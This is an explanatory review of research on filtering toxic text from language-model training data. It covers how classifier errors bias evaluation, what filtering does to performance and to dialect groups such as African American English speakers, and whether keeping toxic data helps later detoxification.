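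Using Perspective both to filter the corpus and to score the model can make filtering look more effective than it is, because both steps share the same errors. If Perspective misses insults in polite language, they stay in the corpus, the model learns them, and the score doesn't count them. If Perspective wrongly flags harmless sentences containing the word "gay", the filter removes them, the model uses the word less, and its score improves without any change in how abusive it is.

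Perspective may also be less reliable on text written by models. Gehman and colleagues agreed with it on 80% of a sample of GPT-2's output, compared with 88% of web documents.

### Twenty-eight models

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, ran the broadest of these experiments. They trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, varying the age, sources and filtering of the data. To test toxicity filters, they started from the Pile and from C4 without its word-list filter, and removed every document that Perspective scored above a threshold, which they lowered in steps from 0.95 to 0.3. They also tried the C4 word list and an inverse filter, which removes the least toxic documents.

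The researchers then tested each model in three ways. For question answering, they trained it briefly on one set of questions and tested it on 27 sets about subjects such as news, science and common sense. For toxicity identification, they trained it on labelled examples of toxic and harmless text and measured how well it classified new examples. For toxic generation, they combined RealToxicityPrompts with a set of prompts about gender, race and religion, and used Perspective to grade the model's output. The table shows the percentage change from the model trained on unfiltered C4.

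| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Question answering | Toxicity identification | Toxic generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (inverse filter) | 92% | +1.7 | +1.4 | +15.6 |
| Score above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7 | −0.9 | −9.0 |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2 | −1.6 | −23.8 |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0 | −1.8 | −35.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7 | −5.2 | −52.1 |
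| Any word on the C4 list | 79% | not given | −1.8 | −25.6 |

(A shorter table in the 2024 version of *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* gives −2.7 for question answering at the 0.5 threshold, apparently copied from the row for 0.3.)

Stricter filters reduced toxic generation, but even the strictest was far from eliminating it. With no filter, 42% of non-toxic prompts and 85% of toxic ones led to at least one toxic continuation. With a threshold of 0.3, those figures fell to 20% and 55%. The same threshold had less effect on the Pile, where toxic generation fell by 31% and toxic prompts still produced a toxic continuation 79% of the time.

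Filtering C4 with the word list reduced toxic generation about as much as filtering it at a Perspective threshold of 0.7, but the word list removed 21% of the text and Perspective removed 14%. Perspective also scored the models' outputs, which may have biased the comparison towards the Perspective filter.

Models trained on filtered text were worse at recognising toxic text, even after each was fine-tuned on labelled examples. At the strictest threshold, most of the loss came from DynaHate, a dataset designed to be hard for classifiers. The score on its last round of examples fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is equivalent to guessing. The inverse filter gave the best identification of any toxicity filter. Longpre and colleagues recommend inverse filters for models that will moderate content. They also suggest that pretraining in general should favour identification, since later steps can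 limit what a model writes.

### Less text or different text?

The stricter filters also left less text, which could explain some of the lost performance on question answering, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge. They trained every model on about 185 billion tokens (88,064 steps of 4,096 passages with 512 tokens each). Without its word-list filter, C4 has roughly 198 billion tokens before near duplicates are removed. The strictest filter would have left around 120 billion, so training would have gone through that text about one and a half times. That much repetition probably explains at most a small part of the lost performance.

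A smaller corpus could still lack variety. But filters that left similar amounts of C4 had quite different effects on question answering:

| Filter | Text kept | Question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Removes low-quality documents | 73% | +1.2% |
| Removes toxic documents (above 0.5) | 76% | −2.0% |
| Removes high-quality documents | 73% | −3.1% |

The kind of text a filter removes therefore seems to matter more than the amount. Documents that Perspective rated as highly toxic were about two and a half times as long as the average C4 document and got higher quality scores than the least toxic documents. A toxicity filter can thus remove a lot of long, well-written text, some of which would help a model answer questions.

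The study didn't include a model trained on a random three quarters of C4, which would have been a better control. Longpre and colleagues also had only enough computing power to run each experiment once, so small differences in the tables could be due to chance.

### Why might quality filters increase toxic output?

The quality filter in these experiments was the one Google used for its PaLM model, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. The mildest version, which kept 91% of C4, improved question answering by 2.5%. Stricter versions helped less, though the one that kept only 46% still improved it by 0.7%. Toxic generation also rose by 7 to 11%.

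Books may be one reason, since those in the Pile contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources, yet the classifier still rated them highly. When Longpre and colleagues trained a model without the Pile's books, which were 7% of the text, toxic generation fell by 6% and question answering performance by 2.7%. Leaving out OpenWebText2, the Pile's collection of pages that Reddit users upvoted, lowered toxic generation by 5% and question answering performance by 1.4%.

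Those figures are only weak evidence that quality filtering made the model much more toxic, though it certainly didn't make the model less toxic. The inverse quality filter, which removes the best-rated documents, also raised toxic generation by about 10%, which is hard to explain if good writing is the cause. The results also contain two sets of scores for the model trained on unfiltered C4, one listed with the toxicity filters and the other with the quality filters. Measured against the first set, the increase from quality filtering would be only about 3 to 6%.

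### What human raters thought

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) compared Perspective's toxicity scores with people's ratings. They started with C4, which had already been filtered with the word list, and made versions without the documents that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. They then trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on these versions. The thresholds were very strict, because only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more. Nearly everything the filters removed was therefore text that Perspective had scored as more likely harmless than toxic.

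The researchers also tried filtering the model's output instead of its training data. The model generated up to four continuations for a separate classifier, trained on Civil Comments, to score. They used the first continuation scored as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic one if none qualified. The table shows the toxicity probability for each approach.

| Training data | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
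|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 100% | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Threshold 0.2 | 85% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Threshold 0.1 | 57% | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| Threshold 0.05 | 22% | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| C4, with output filter | 100% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Threshold 0.05, with output filter | 22% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

By the formula above, going from 0.44 to 0.17 on non-toxic prompts is like going from one toxic continuation in 43 to one in 135. That is a large improvement, but the output filter did better without removing any training data, and using both methods worked best. However, the output filter has to run every time the model generates text, and it doesn't protect anyone who runs a downloaded copy of the model without it.

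Welbl and colleagues then asked people to judge whether continuations added to the toxicity of the prompt. At least three of 49 annotators rated each of 300 samples per method. The average human ratings fell along with Perspective's scores, and methods that did better on one measure generally did better on the other. So the improvement was not just a result of using Perspective both to filter the text and to score the continuations.

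Annotators' judgments differed most from Perspective's scores on the continuations that Perspective scored as most toxic. Among those scoring above 0.75, annotators judged far fewer to be toxic after strong filtering, and for the most heavily filtered models most were false positives. For the model with the strictest training filter, 30% of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

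As with filters on web pages, the rarer toxic text is, the larger the share of flags that are mistakes. Suppose a model writes 1,000 continuations, 50 of them toxic, and Perspective flags 40 of those along with 10 harmless ones, so four out of five flags are correct. If filtering cuts the toxic continuations to five, Perspective might flag four of them and the same 10 harmless ones, and fewer than a third of its flags would be correct. The number of flags would fall by 72% while the number of toxic continuations fell by 90%, so Perspective would understate the improvement. But a developer who keeps filtering to eliminate the last 14 flags will mostly be removing harmless uses of words like "gay".

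The grader's mistakes can also create differences between groups. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the toxicity probability under the strictest filter was 0.22 for prompts in African American English and 0.14 for prompts in White-aligned English. Human raters did not find this gap. Their average rating, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.11 to 0.02 for the first group and from 0.10 to 0.04 for the second. With 100 samples in each group, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

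Some of the errors come from the test itself. Cutting off a continuation after 20 tokens can split a word, so one that begins with "ass" may look like an insult. Welbl and colleagues repeated the test with longer continuations and complete sentences. The overall results were similar, but people agreed with Perspective more often.

The model trained with the strictest filter predicted ordinary C4 text about as badly as an unfiltered model less than a third its size. On LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and 34% on the most toxic, and it rose by different amounts for different social groups. The model's generated text was still about as grammatical and easy to understand as an unfiltered model's. The filter removed 78% of the documents, so some of the damage may have come from having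 less varied data.

### Filtering with trigger phrases

A filter that doesn't rely on Perspective avoids much of the circularity. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, built one at the AI company Cohere. They first trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 366 gigabytes of unfiltered web text. They then wrote four "trigger phrases" expressing views they wanted to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American." For each document, they gave the model an excerpt from the beginning, added a trigger phrase, and calculated how likely the model thought the phrase was to come next. The document's score was the highest result for any phrase:

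score(d) = max over t of log P(t | d)

where d is the excerpt and t is a trigger phrase. A racist slogan is a more natural continuation of a racist rant than of a cake recipe, so the rant gets a higher score, even if it contains no slurs. The researchers removed documents scoring above −4 after first applying a word list. (The score is probably an average per token, since a whole sentence would rarely be that likely.) The likelihood filter mostly removed documents that Perspective would have kept.

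Eleven people at the company checked a sample and found that 9.4% of the high-scoring documents were harmful, compared with 0.7% of the rest. But 83% of the high-scoring documents were harmless, and another 6% discussed or argued against harmful views. One removed page contained a newspaper's rules for keeping its comment section civil. Pages about politics probably make any political slogan seem more likely, whatever side they take.

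Ngo and colleagues trained models of 355 million parameters on each version of the data and used Perspective to score 5,000 continuations from each model. The maximum toxicity score was 0.93 without a filter, 0.88 with the word list, and 0.78 with the word list and all four trigger phrases. Training the word-list model further on the more heavily filtered text lowered its maximum to 0.80, close to the 0.78 reached by training on that text from scratch.

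Other results suggest that chance accounts for some of these differences. Using one trigger phrase gave a score of 0.75, better than using all four, even though four phrases remove more text. On LAMBADA, the word list cut accuracy from 68.0% to 62.2%, and adding the likelihood filter raised it to 67.5%. Removing a little more text is unlikely to recover five points on its own. Still, the direction of the toxicity result agrees with the other studies, and it came from a filter that doesn't make the same mistakes as the grader.

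### Newer tests with better controls

These experiments used base models from 2021 to 2023, which are tiny by current standards. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) also used small models in *IF-GUIDE*, but they fixed one of the main weaknesses of the earlier experiments by replacing the text they filtered out with clean text, so that every model had the same amount to learn from. They trained four models of 160 million to one billion parameters from scratch, making four passes through a billion tokens of OpenWebText. One filter used a list of banned words, and the other removed text that the Detoxify classifier scored above 0.25.

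Filtering with the word list lowered the one-billion-parameter Pythia model's toxicity probability across toxic and non-toxic prompts from 0.59 to 0.45, and filtering with the classifier lowered it to 0.36. The other models improved by similar amounts. The filtered models predicted non-toxic web text slightly better than the unfiltered one, and accuracy on LAMBADA fell by only one to two points. So removing toxic text can make a model less toxic without making it much worse at predicting text when a developer has other text to replace it, though these models were trained on far too little text to be useful.

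Coalson and colleagues used Detoxify both to filter the training data and to score the models, to give the filter its best chance. They also scored the one-billion-parameter model with a second classifier, trained to find subtler abuse such as stereotyping. The Detoxify filter reduced toxicity probability by 40% according to Detoxify, but by 27% according to the second classifier. The word list's reduction shrank less, from 24% to 19%. This comparison gives a rough idea of how much better a filter's results look when the same classifier does the scoring, although some of the gap may arise because subtle abuse is harder to filter.

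The test may also have overstated the benefit of filtering. The prompts and the training text both came from OpenWebText, so the unfiltered models could have been trained on some of the test sentences, including their toxic endings. The filter would have removed many of those endings.

In a separate experiment, Coalson and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate which training documents contributed most to toxic output, then removed them and retrained the smallest model. Removing up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%, and removing half reduced it by only 33% while making the model much worse at predicting text. The ordinary Detoxify filter did better than this method, which picked out many documents that were influential because of common words like "the" rather than anything toxic.

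### Larger models

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of toxicity filters on much larger models, and the indirect evidence about scale is mixed. Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, had almost the same toxicity probabilities as a version of GPT-2 more than a thousand times smaller, which suggests that size alone doesn't make a model less toxic. In tests by Coalson and colleagues, the Detoxify filter cut toxicity probability by 46% in the smallest model and about 40% in the two largest, but the range of sizes is too narrow to predict the effect in much larger models.

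Recent studies with suitable controls have mostly addressed other questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained models on filtered and unfiltered data, with 550 billion tokens for each model. This was a much larger test than any described above, but the filters removed text about dangerous biology. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026), in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, compared removing toxic sentences with removing the same number of non-toxic ones, the control missing from the work by Longpre and colleagues. But they used small models that fill in missing words, and measured stereotypes rather than toxic output. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) added toxic Reddit comments to the training of an existing Olmo model and used non-toxic Reddit comments as a control. It didn't train a model from scratch, partly because of the cost.

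The models people use have also gone through post-training, which can itself reduce toxic output and may work differently on a model trained on little abusive text. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tests whether keeping toxic text in the pretraining data can help post-training. Current developers often both filter the pretraining data and train for safety afterward. For example, Reflection removed "not safe for work" text from Beam's pretraining data, then trained a second copy of the model for safety and combined its abilities with the main one's.

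## Do the groups whose text is removed get a worse model?

Critics of these filters argue that uneven removal eventually hurts people. In their account, a filter removes much of the text by or about a group, so the model learns from few examples of that text and has a higher loss on it. The model then misunderstands members of the group, gives them worse answers or describes them in stereotypes. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) applies this argument to African American English (AAE), claiming that models are "structurally starved" of the dialect and that reward models later penalise it.

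The evidence gets weaker at each step from removing text to harming users. Researchers have counted what several filters remove and found large differences between groups, though the figures for dialect are rough. In one experiment, toxicity filters raised loss more for some groups than for others. Only one published case traces a change in a model's output back to a filter, and it concerns images. Nobody seems to have measured whether a filter harmed a model's users.

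The word "starved" also overstates the filters' role. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites AAE's tiny share of major corpora, but that share doesn't show how scarce the dialect was before filtering, and removing C4's blocklist would hardly raise the share.

### Loss on text by and about different groups

Welbl and colleagues provide the best evidence that filters raise loss unevenly. They tested their models, trained on C4 with and without strict Perspective filters, on text by and about different groups. For text about groups, they used Wikipedia sentences, 3,204 about male and female actors and 7,657 about Americans of European, African, Asian and Hispanic descent. For dialect, they used tweets that the 2016 detector had assigned to AAE or White-aligned English with a probability above 0.8. They compared each filtered model with the unfiltered one on the same text, so a group whose text was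 hard to predict even without filtering wouldn't distort the result.

Filtering raised loss on every group's text, but by different amounts. The unfiltered model had almost the same loss on sentences about male actors (3.412) and female actors (3.414), and filtering raised it more on those about female actors. The unfiltered model had lower loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than on those about European Americans (3.68), yet filtering raised loss most on those about Hispanic Americans. In these cases, the filters created a disadvantage that the unfiltered model didn't have.

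Dialect was different, because AAE was already at a disadvantage. The unfiltered model's loss was 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on White-aligned ones. Researchers often convert loss into perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between:

perplexity = e^loss

By this measure, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 252 equally likely tokens on AAE tweets and 118 on White-aligned ones. Filtering raised loss more on the AAE tweets. Welbl and colleagues attribute the gap before filtering to the scarcity of AAE in C4. Scarcity probably explains part of the gap, but tweets with unusual spellings are harder to predict in any dialect.

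The experiment is a limited guide to ordinary filters. Its thresholds, 0.05 to 0.2, are far below the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues consider advisable for moderating comments. They note that Jigsaw's efforts to reduce bias in Perspective concentrate on high scores, so filtering at low scores may be more biased. The strictest filter also removed 78% of the documents. Removing that much text at random might also raise loss most on rarer kinds of writing, but the study had no randomly reduced corpus for comparison. Because the "unfiltered" C4 had already gone through the word list, the results don't show what the word list did.

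### What loss can miss

A small change in loss doesn't rule out a large change in what a model writes. Welbl and colleagues prove this for filters on a model's output. Suppose a filter rejects nearly every text about actresses and lets one through with probability ε. For a document of n tokens, the filter raises loss per token by at most

−ln(ε) / n

If the filter passes one in 100 million texts about actresses and a document has 500 tokens, the loss per token increases by at most 18.4 / 500, or about 0.04. The model would almost never write about actresses, but its loss on text about them would hardly change, because the penalty for rejecting a document applies once and is averaged over all its tokens. Welbl and colleagues expect training filters to have a similar problem, and conclude that a small gap in loss can't rule out bias, though a large one can demonstrate it.

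Conversely, a model with a higher loss on AAE tweets may be worse at predicting the next spelling but still understand a question in AAE well. Loss is therefore only moderate evidence of how well a model works for anyone.

### Detoxifying a finished model

Xu and colleagues came closer to measuring how well a model serves these groups, but they didn't filter pretraining data. They applied four methods of reducing toxic output to the medium-sized GPT-2, which was already trained. One method trained the model further on non-toxic comments. Two others, PPLM and GeDi, steered it away from toxic wording during generation, and the last generated ten continuations and kept the least toxic. All four relied on labels from Civil Comments, the same kind of data that developers use to train toxicity filters.

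The researchers tested the models on non-toxic tweets in African American English (AAE), versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and 1,000 non-toxic tweets containing words such as "gay" or "Muslim". The detoxification method PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the tweets with identity mentions. With GeDi, another detoxification method, the gap between dialects widened as they increased its strength. GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

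Crowd workers then compared continuations from the detoxified models with GPT-2's own. The researchers used 50 prompts in each dialect, and three workers judged each pair. The detoxified models' text was less toxic but usually lower in quality, and the drop in quality was larger after AAE prompts. Workers judged GeDi's continuation more on-topic half as often after AAE prompts as after White-aligned ones. The workers may not have known AAE well, so their judgements of style and fluency are less certain.

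These results support the critics' mechanism by analogy. If labels treat AAE and the word "gay" as signs of toxicity, a method that uses those labels will push a model away from both, and a pretraining filter built on the same labels should have some of the same effect. But a filter is a much gentler intervention than GeDi, because it only removes examples while GeDi changes the probability of every word, so the 400-fold gap isn't an estimate of a filter's effect. The method closest to a filter was further training on non-toxic comments. It was the only one that people didn't rate as less fluent than GPT-2, but it also tended to change the subject after AAE prompts.

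Xu and colleagues warn that AAE speakers might have to switch to mainstream English to get good answers, and that a model that avoids certain identities could add to the stigma around them. Their example is Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam. They didn't measure these effects on users.

### A filter that removed women from pictures

The clearest case of a filter changing a model's output comes from image generation. In 2022, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* described how the company removed violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures it used for training. The company set its filters to catch nearly everything objectionable, accepting many false positives. The filters removed about 5% of the pictures, and most of those removed didn't break the company's content policy.

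To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with the same settings, one on the filtered pictures and the other on the unfiltered ones. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model generated more men than women, and the filtered model generated almost only men.

OpenAI then compared the captions in the two datasets and found that filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. To explain the difference, the company suggested that the original pictures may have shown women in sexual contexts more often and that its classifiers may have been biased.

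The captions shifted much less than the pictures. If both words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up 48% of their combined uses afterward. The dataset-wide average may hide larger losses in particular settings, or the model may exaggerate small imbalances. The CEO prompt may also be an extreme case, since OpenAI chose it as an example and didn't publish counts for it.

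The company corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. In its example, the dataset starts with equal numbers of cat and dog pictures, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Two thirds of the remaining pictures then show cats, and counting each remaining dog picture twice restores the balance.

To do this without choosing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. Each picture's weight was

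weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set, the picture gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2, or 4. The classifier has to be fairly weak for this to work. A perfect one would learn exactly which pictures the filter removes and give all the remaining pictures the same weight, which would correct nothing. A weaker one detects only broad types of picture that have become rarer, such as pictures of dogs.

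After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were both within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI then trained the filtered GLIDE model further with the new weights. The model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples OpenAI had found, which makes it more likely that the filter had caused the change in behavior.

Reweighting restores only the balance of the original data, so the model would still draw more male CEOs than female ones. It also can't bring back a type of picture that a filter has removed completely. For text, reweighting could give more weight to the AAE that survived filtering, but much of that is song lyrics, spam and imitation. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that for its next image model, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for particularly important categories. This left more training data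 and reduced the bias against generating women.

### Dialect prejudice in language models

No published study has traced a text filter's effect on how well the model works for the groups whose text was removed, but there is good evidence that language models respond differently to African American English (AAE) than to mainstream English. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models tweets in AAE or mainstream English, without mentioning race, and measured which adjectives, jobs and verdicts the models gave the highest probability for the writer.

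The adjectives the models chose for AAE writers were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in people since 1933. The models also matched AAE writers with less prestigious jobs. In invented trials where the only evidence was one text, they convicted 68.7% of AAE writers and 62.1% of writers of mainstream English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of AAE writers and 22.8% of the others. The models' associations were much more positive when the researchers mentioned African Americans directly.

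Newer tests show similar patterns. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally rated the AAE versions worse, and the gap grew when they rated both versions together, as an employer might when ranking applicants. Further training to give both versions the same score reduced the gap for some traits, but less reliably when the models rated the tweets side by side.

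*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six post-trained models. When asked to choose the better continuation of an AAE tweet, most chose mainstream English more often than AAE. The models also labeled tweets in both dialects as positive, negative or neutral. Even after the researchers excluded tweets whose meaning might have changed in translation, 13 to 48% got different labels in the two dialects. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found that three models, when writing AAE, didn't use it as native speakers do.

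These are mostly laboratory tasks, and the models date from 2025 or earlier where the papers name them. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) summarises an earlier study that is closer to ordinary use. In that study, native speakers of ten varieties of English rated answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found the answers to less prestigious varieties more stereotyping and condescending. This is fair evidence of worse service, though it doesn't identify the cause.

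### Does higher loss lead to prejudice?

Abdullah and Orji test most directly whether models are more prejudiced against dialects they predict badly. They gave ten models 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured the probability the models assigned to various adjectives for a tenant, neighbour or roommate. The last column converts their average scores into changes in probability.

| Variety | Average perplexity | Probability of negative adjectives, compared with mainstream American English |
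|---|---|---|
| African American English | 243 | about 17% higher |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 195 | about 13% higher |
| Mainstream American English | 71 | (baseline) |
| Nigerian Standard English | 46 | about 15% lower |

The correlation between perplexity and negative adjectives is 0.92, but it is calculated from only four points. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 8% of the time. The differences between dialects were also only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as those the researchers got by changing a trivial detail, such as whether a person liked red or blue.

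Some of the differences in perplexity may come from how the researchers made the texts. A language model wrote both sets of Nigerian sentences, and machine-written prose tends to be easy for models to predict. That could explain why Nigerian Standard English scored better than American English written by people. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* has a similar problem. It reports a perplexity of 67.7 on AAE and 15.5 on mainstream English for a large Llama model, but people wrote the AAE tweets and Google's Gemini wrote the mainstream versions.

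Hofmann and colleagues found that larger models predicted AAE better than smaller ones did, but associated it with worse stereotypes. So lowering a model's loss on a dialect doesn't necessarily make the model fairer to the dialect's speakers. Loss and prejudice could still be linked across dialects, since this finding compares models.

### Why the filters can't take all the blame

The models in these studies had many things in common besides filters, including being trained on text from the web. If AAE was scarce there before filtering, a model would predict it badly whatever the filter did.

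The web also contains prejudiced text about AAE speakers, including parodies of how they talk. Hofmann and colleagues think models learn their prejudice from such text, and that filters and human feedback remove open racism but leave the subtler kind. If so, the filters removed too little prejudiced text, whereas the critics argue that filters remove too much text overall. Restoring everything a filter removed could bring back mockery along with ordinary AAE.

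GPT-2 showed dialect prejudice even though it had no post-training and OpenAI disclosed no word list or toxicity classifier for its training data. So neither post-training nor that kind of toxicity filter is necessary for the prejudice to appear. Popularity filters may still contribute, because GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had upvoted.

Post-training can still matter in newer models, because annotators who misread AAE as rude can affect the reward model as well as the toxicity filter. Reward models are also less accurate on AAE texts. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, for which OpenAI had added training with human feedback. The stereotypes expressed openly were more favourable in GPT-3.5, but the hidden ones didn't differ significantly. This suggests that human feedback failed to remove the hidden prejudice, though the two models may differ in other ways.

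*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* suggests that missing knowledge is only part of the problem. The researchers calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on AAE and on mainstream text, then added some of that difference while the model ran, without any new training. After an AAE tweet, Phi-4 chose the AAE continuation 58% of the time, up from 39%, and the other five models improved by similar amounts. Three native speakers on the research team, who didn't know which text was which, judged the adjusted models' writing closer to the dialect in 73% of comparisons and further from it in 10%.

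The models had therefore already learned a good deal of AAE but weren't using it. However, the adjustment lowered perplexity on AAE by only 4 to 13%, so most of the gap in prediction remained. Scarce training data could explain the rest of the gap, and filters could be one reason the data is scarce.

### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could separate these causes by training two models that differ in only one filter, with the same number of training tokens and the same full post-training. A third model, trained after removing an equal amount of text at random, would show whether any damage came simply from having less text. They would need to repeat each run because small differences can arise by chance.

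Speakers of the dialect should then use the finished assistants without knowing which is which. They should write their own questions, since machine translations can distort the comparison, and judge whether each answer is correct, useful and respectful. Speakers of mainstream English would do the same. The effect of the filter on the gap between the two groups is

effect = (M_filtered − A_filtered) − (M_unfiltered − A_unfiltered)

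where M is the share of good answers for mainstream speakers and A is the share for AAE speakers. Suppose the unfiltered model gives good answers to 80% of mainstream speakers' questions and 70% of AAE speakers', and the filtered model to 79% and 66%. The gap grows from 10 points to 13, so the filter accounts for three points, and the other ten have other causes. Detecting an effect that small reliably would take about 6,600 independent judgements for each of the four percentages.

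Much of the material for this experiment already exists. C4 is available with and without its word-list filter, and either version is large enough for a run of 150 billion tokens without repeating text. The Allen Institute for AI has published its post-training methods. However, the word list changes the amount of AAE in C4 so little that the experiment might find no effect on how well the model handles the dialect, even if stricter filters have one. FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu would be a stronger test, because the educational classifier lowers AAE's share of the corpus far more. The classifier also changes the subjects and style of the whole corpus, so the researchers would need another version of FineWeb-Edu with only the removed AAE documents put back.

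## Is it better to remove toxic text, or to keep it and train the model not to imitate it?

Most people use models that have gone through post-training, so they are affected by how toxic a model remains after its developers have tried to correct it. Developers may therefore have a reason to keep toxic text, because base models trained on filtered data are somewhat worse at recognising abuse, and a model that recognises abuse poorly may also be harder to train not to produce it.

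### Adding 4chan to the training data

Harvard researchers tested this directly in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained models with about a billion parameters on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, while C4 stayed at about 20 billion tokens so that adding 4chan posts didn't reduce the amount of clean text. They trained each version twice.

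The researchers expected the extra abuse to make toxicity easier to remove because of how models store information. A model represents many features of a text, such as its language, its subject or its rudeness, as directions in the space of its internal activity. It has more features to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The paper measures a feature's "entanglement" by its largest overlap with any other feature:

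entanglement(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

Here v_i is the direction for feature i, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means the feature's direction doesn't overlap with any other, and 1 means it lies on the same line as one of them. Suppose the direction for toxicity overlaps by 0.8 with the direction for the topic of immigration. Pushing the model one unit away from toxicity would also push it 0.8 units away from immigration. If the overlap were 0.2, it would push the model only 0.2 units away from immigration.

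The researchers first tested the idea on tiny models that had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. Any arrangement leaves some patterns overlapping by at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or 0.43. Patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped more than common ones, and their overlap fell as the researchers added examples of them. Toxic text is rare in C4, so they reasoned that adding more of it should also separate toxicity from other features.

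They then compared four ways of making the larger models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. The others were an instruction to be respectful, supervised finetuning on example answers, and preference training on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows average toxicity, scored from 0 to 100 by Perspective API, for prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about 13 minority groups. It also shows each model's loss on ordinary web text.

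| Correction | ToxiGen, clean model | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean model | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
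| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised finetuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without correction, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model. With any of the corrections, it was less toxic than the clean model with the same correction. The benefit of 4chan data levelled off or shrank beyond 10%, depending on the method.

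Preference training matters most here because developers already use it routinely. It lowered the 4chan model's ToxiGen score from 49.5 to 27.5 but barely changed the clean model's. The two models ended with almost the same loss. Supervised finetuning removed little more than the toxicity that the 4chan data had added.

### How far the result goes

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. In the larger models, the researchers didn't measure overlap between features. They measured how accurately a simple classifier could detect toxicity from parts of the model's internal activity. Average accuracy rose by about one percentage point when 4chan made up 25% of the data. More of the parts became highly accurate, which should help, since steering adjusts only the 30 best. But if toxicity really were less entangled in the 4chan model, steering should damage its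 other abilities less, and at medium and strong settings its loss rose about twice as much as the clean model's. (The same setting may have moved its internal activity further, so this doesn't refute the explanation.)

The extra loss also makes some of the gains look larger than they are. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss by 0.61, which means it was choosing among almost twice as many plausible tokens at each step. It is fairer to compare models with similar loss, and the 4chan model's advantage on RealToxicityPrompts then disappears. It scored 14.3 with medium steering and a loss of 2.85, while the clean model scored 13.3 with strong steering and a loss of 2.88. The advantage remains on ToxiGen, where the 4chan model scored 8.2 and the clean model 19.8, perhaps partly because the researchers had trained their toxicity detectors on ToxiGen's sentences.

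Perspective graded all the output, so a corrected model could have improved its score partly by avoiding words such as "gay". The study had no human raters to check for this.

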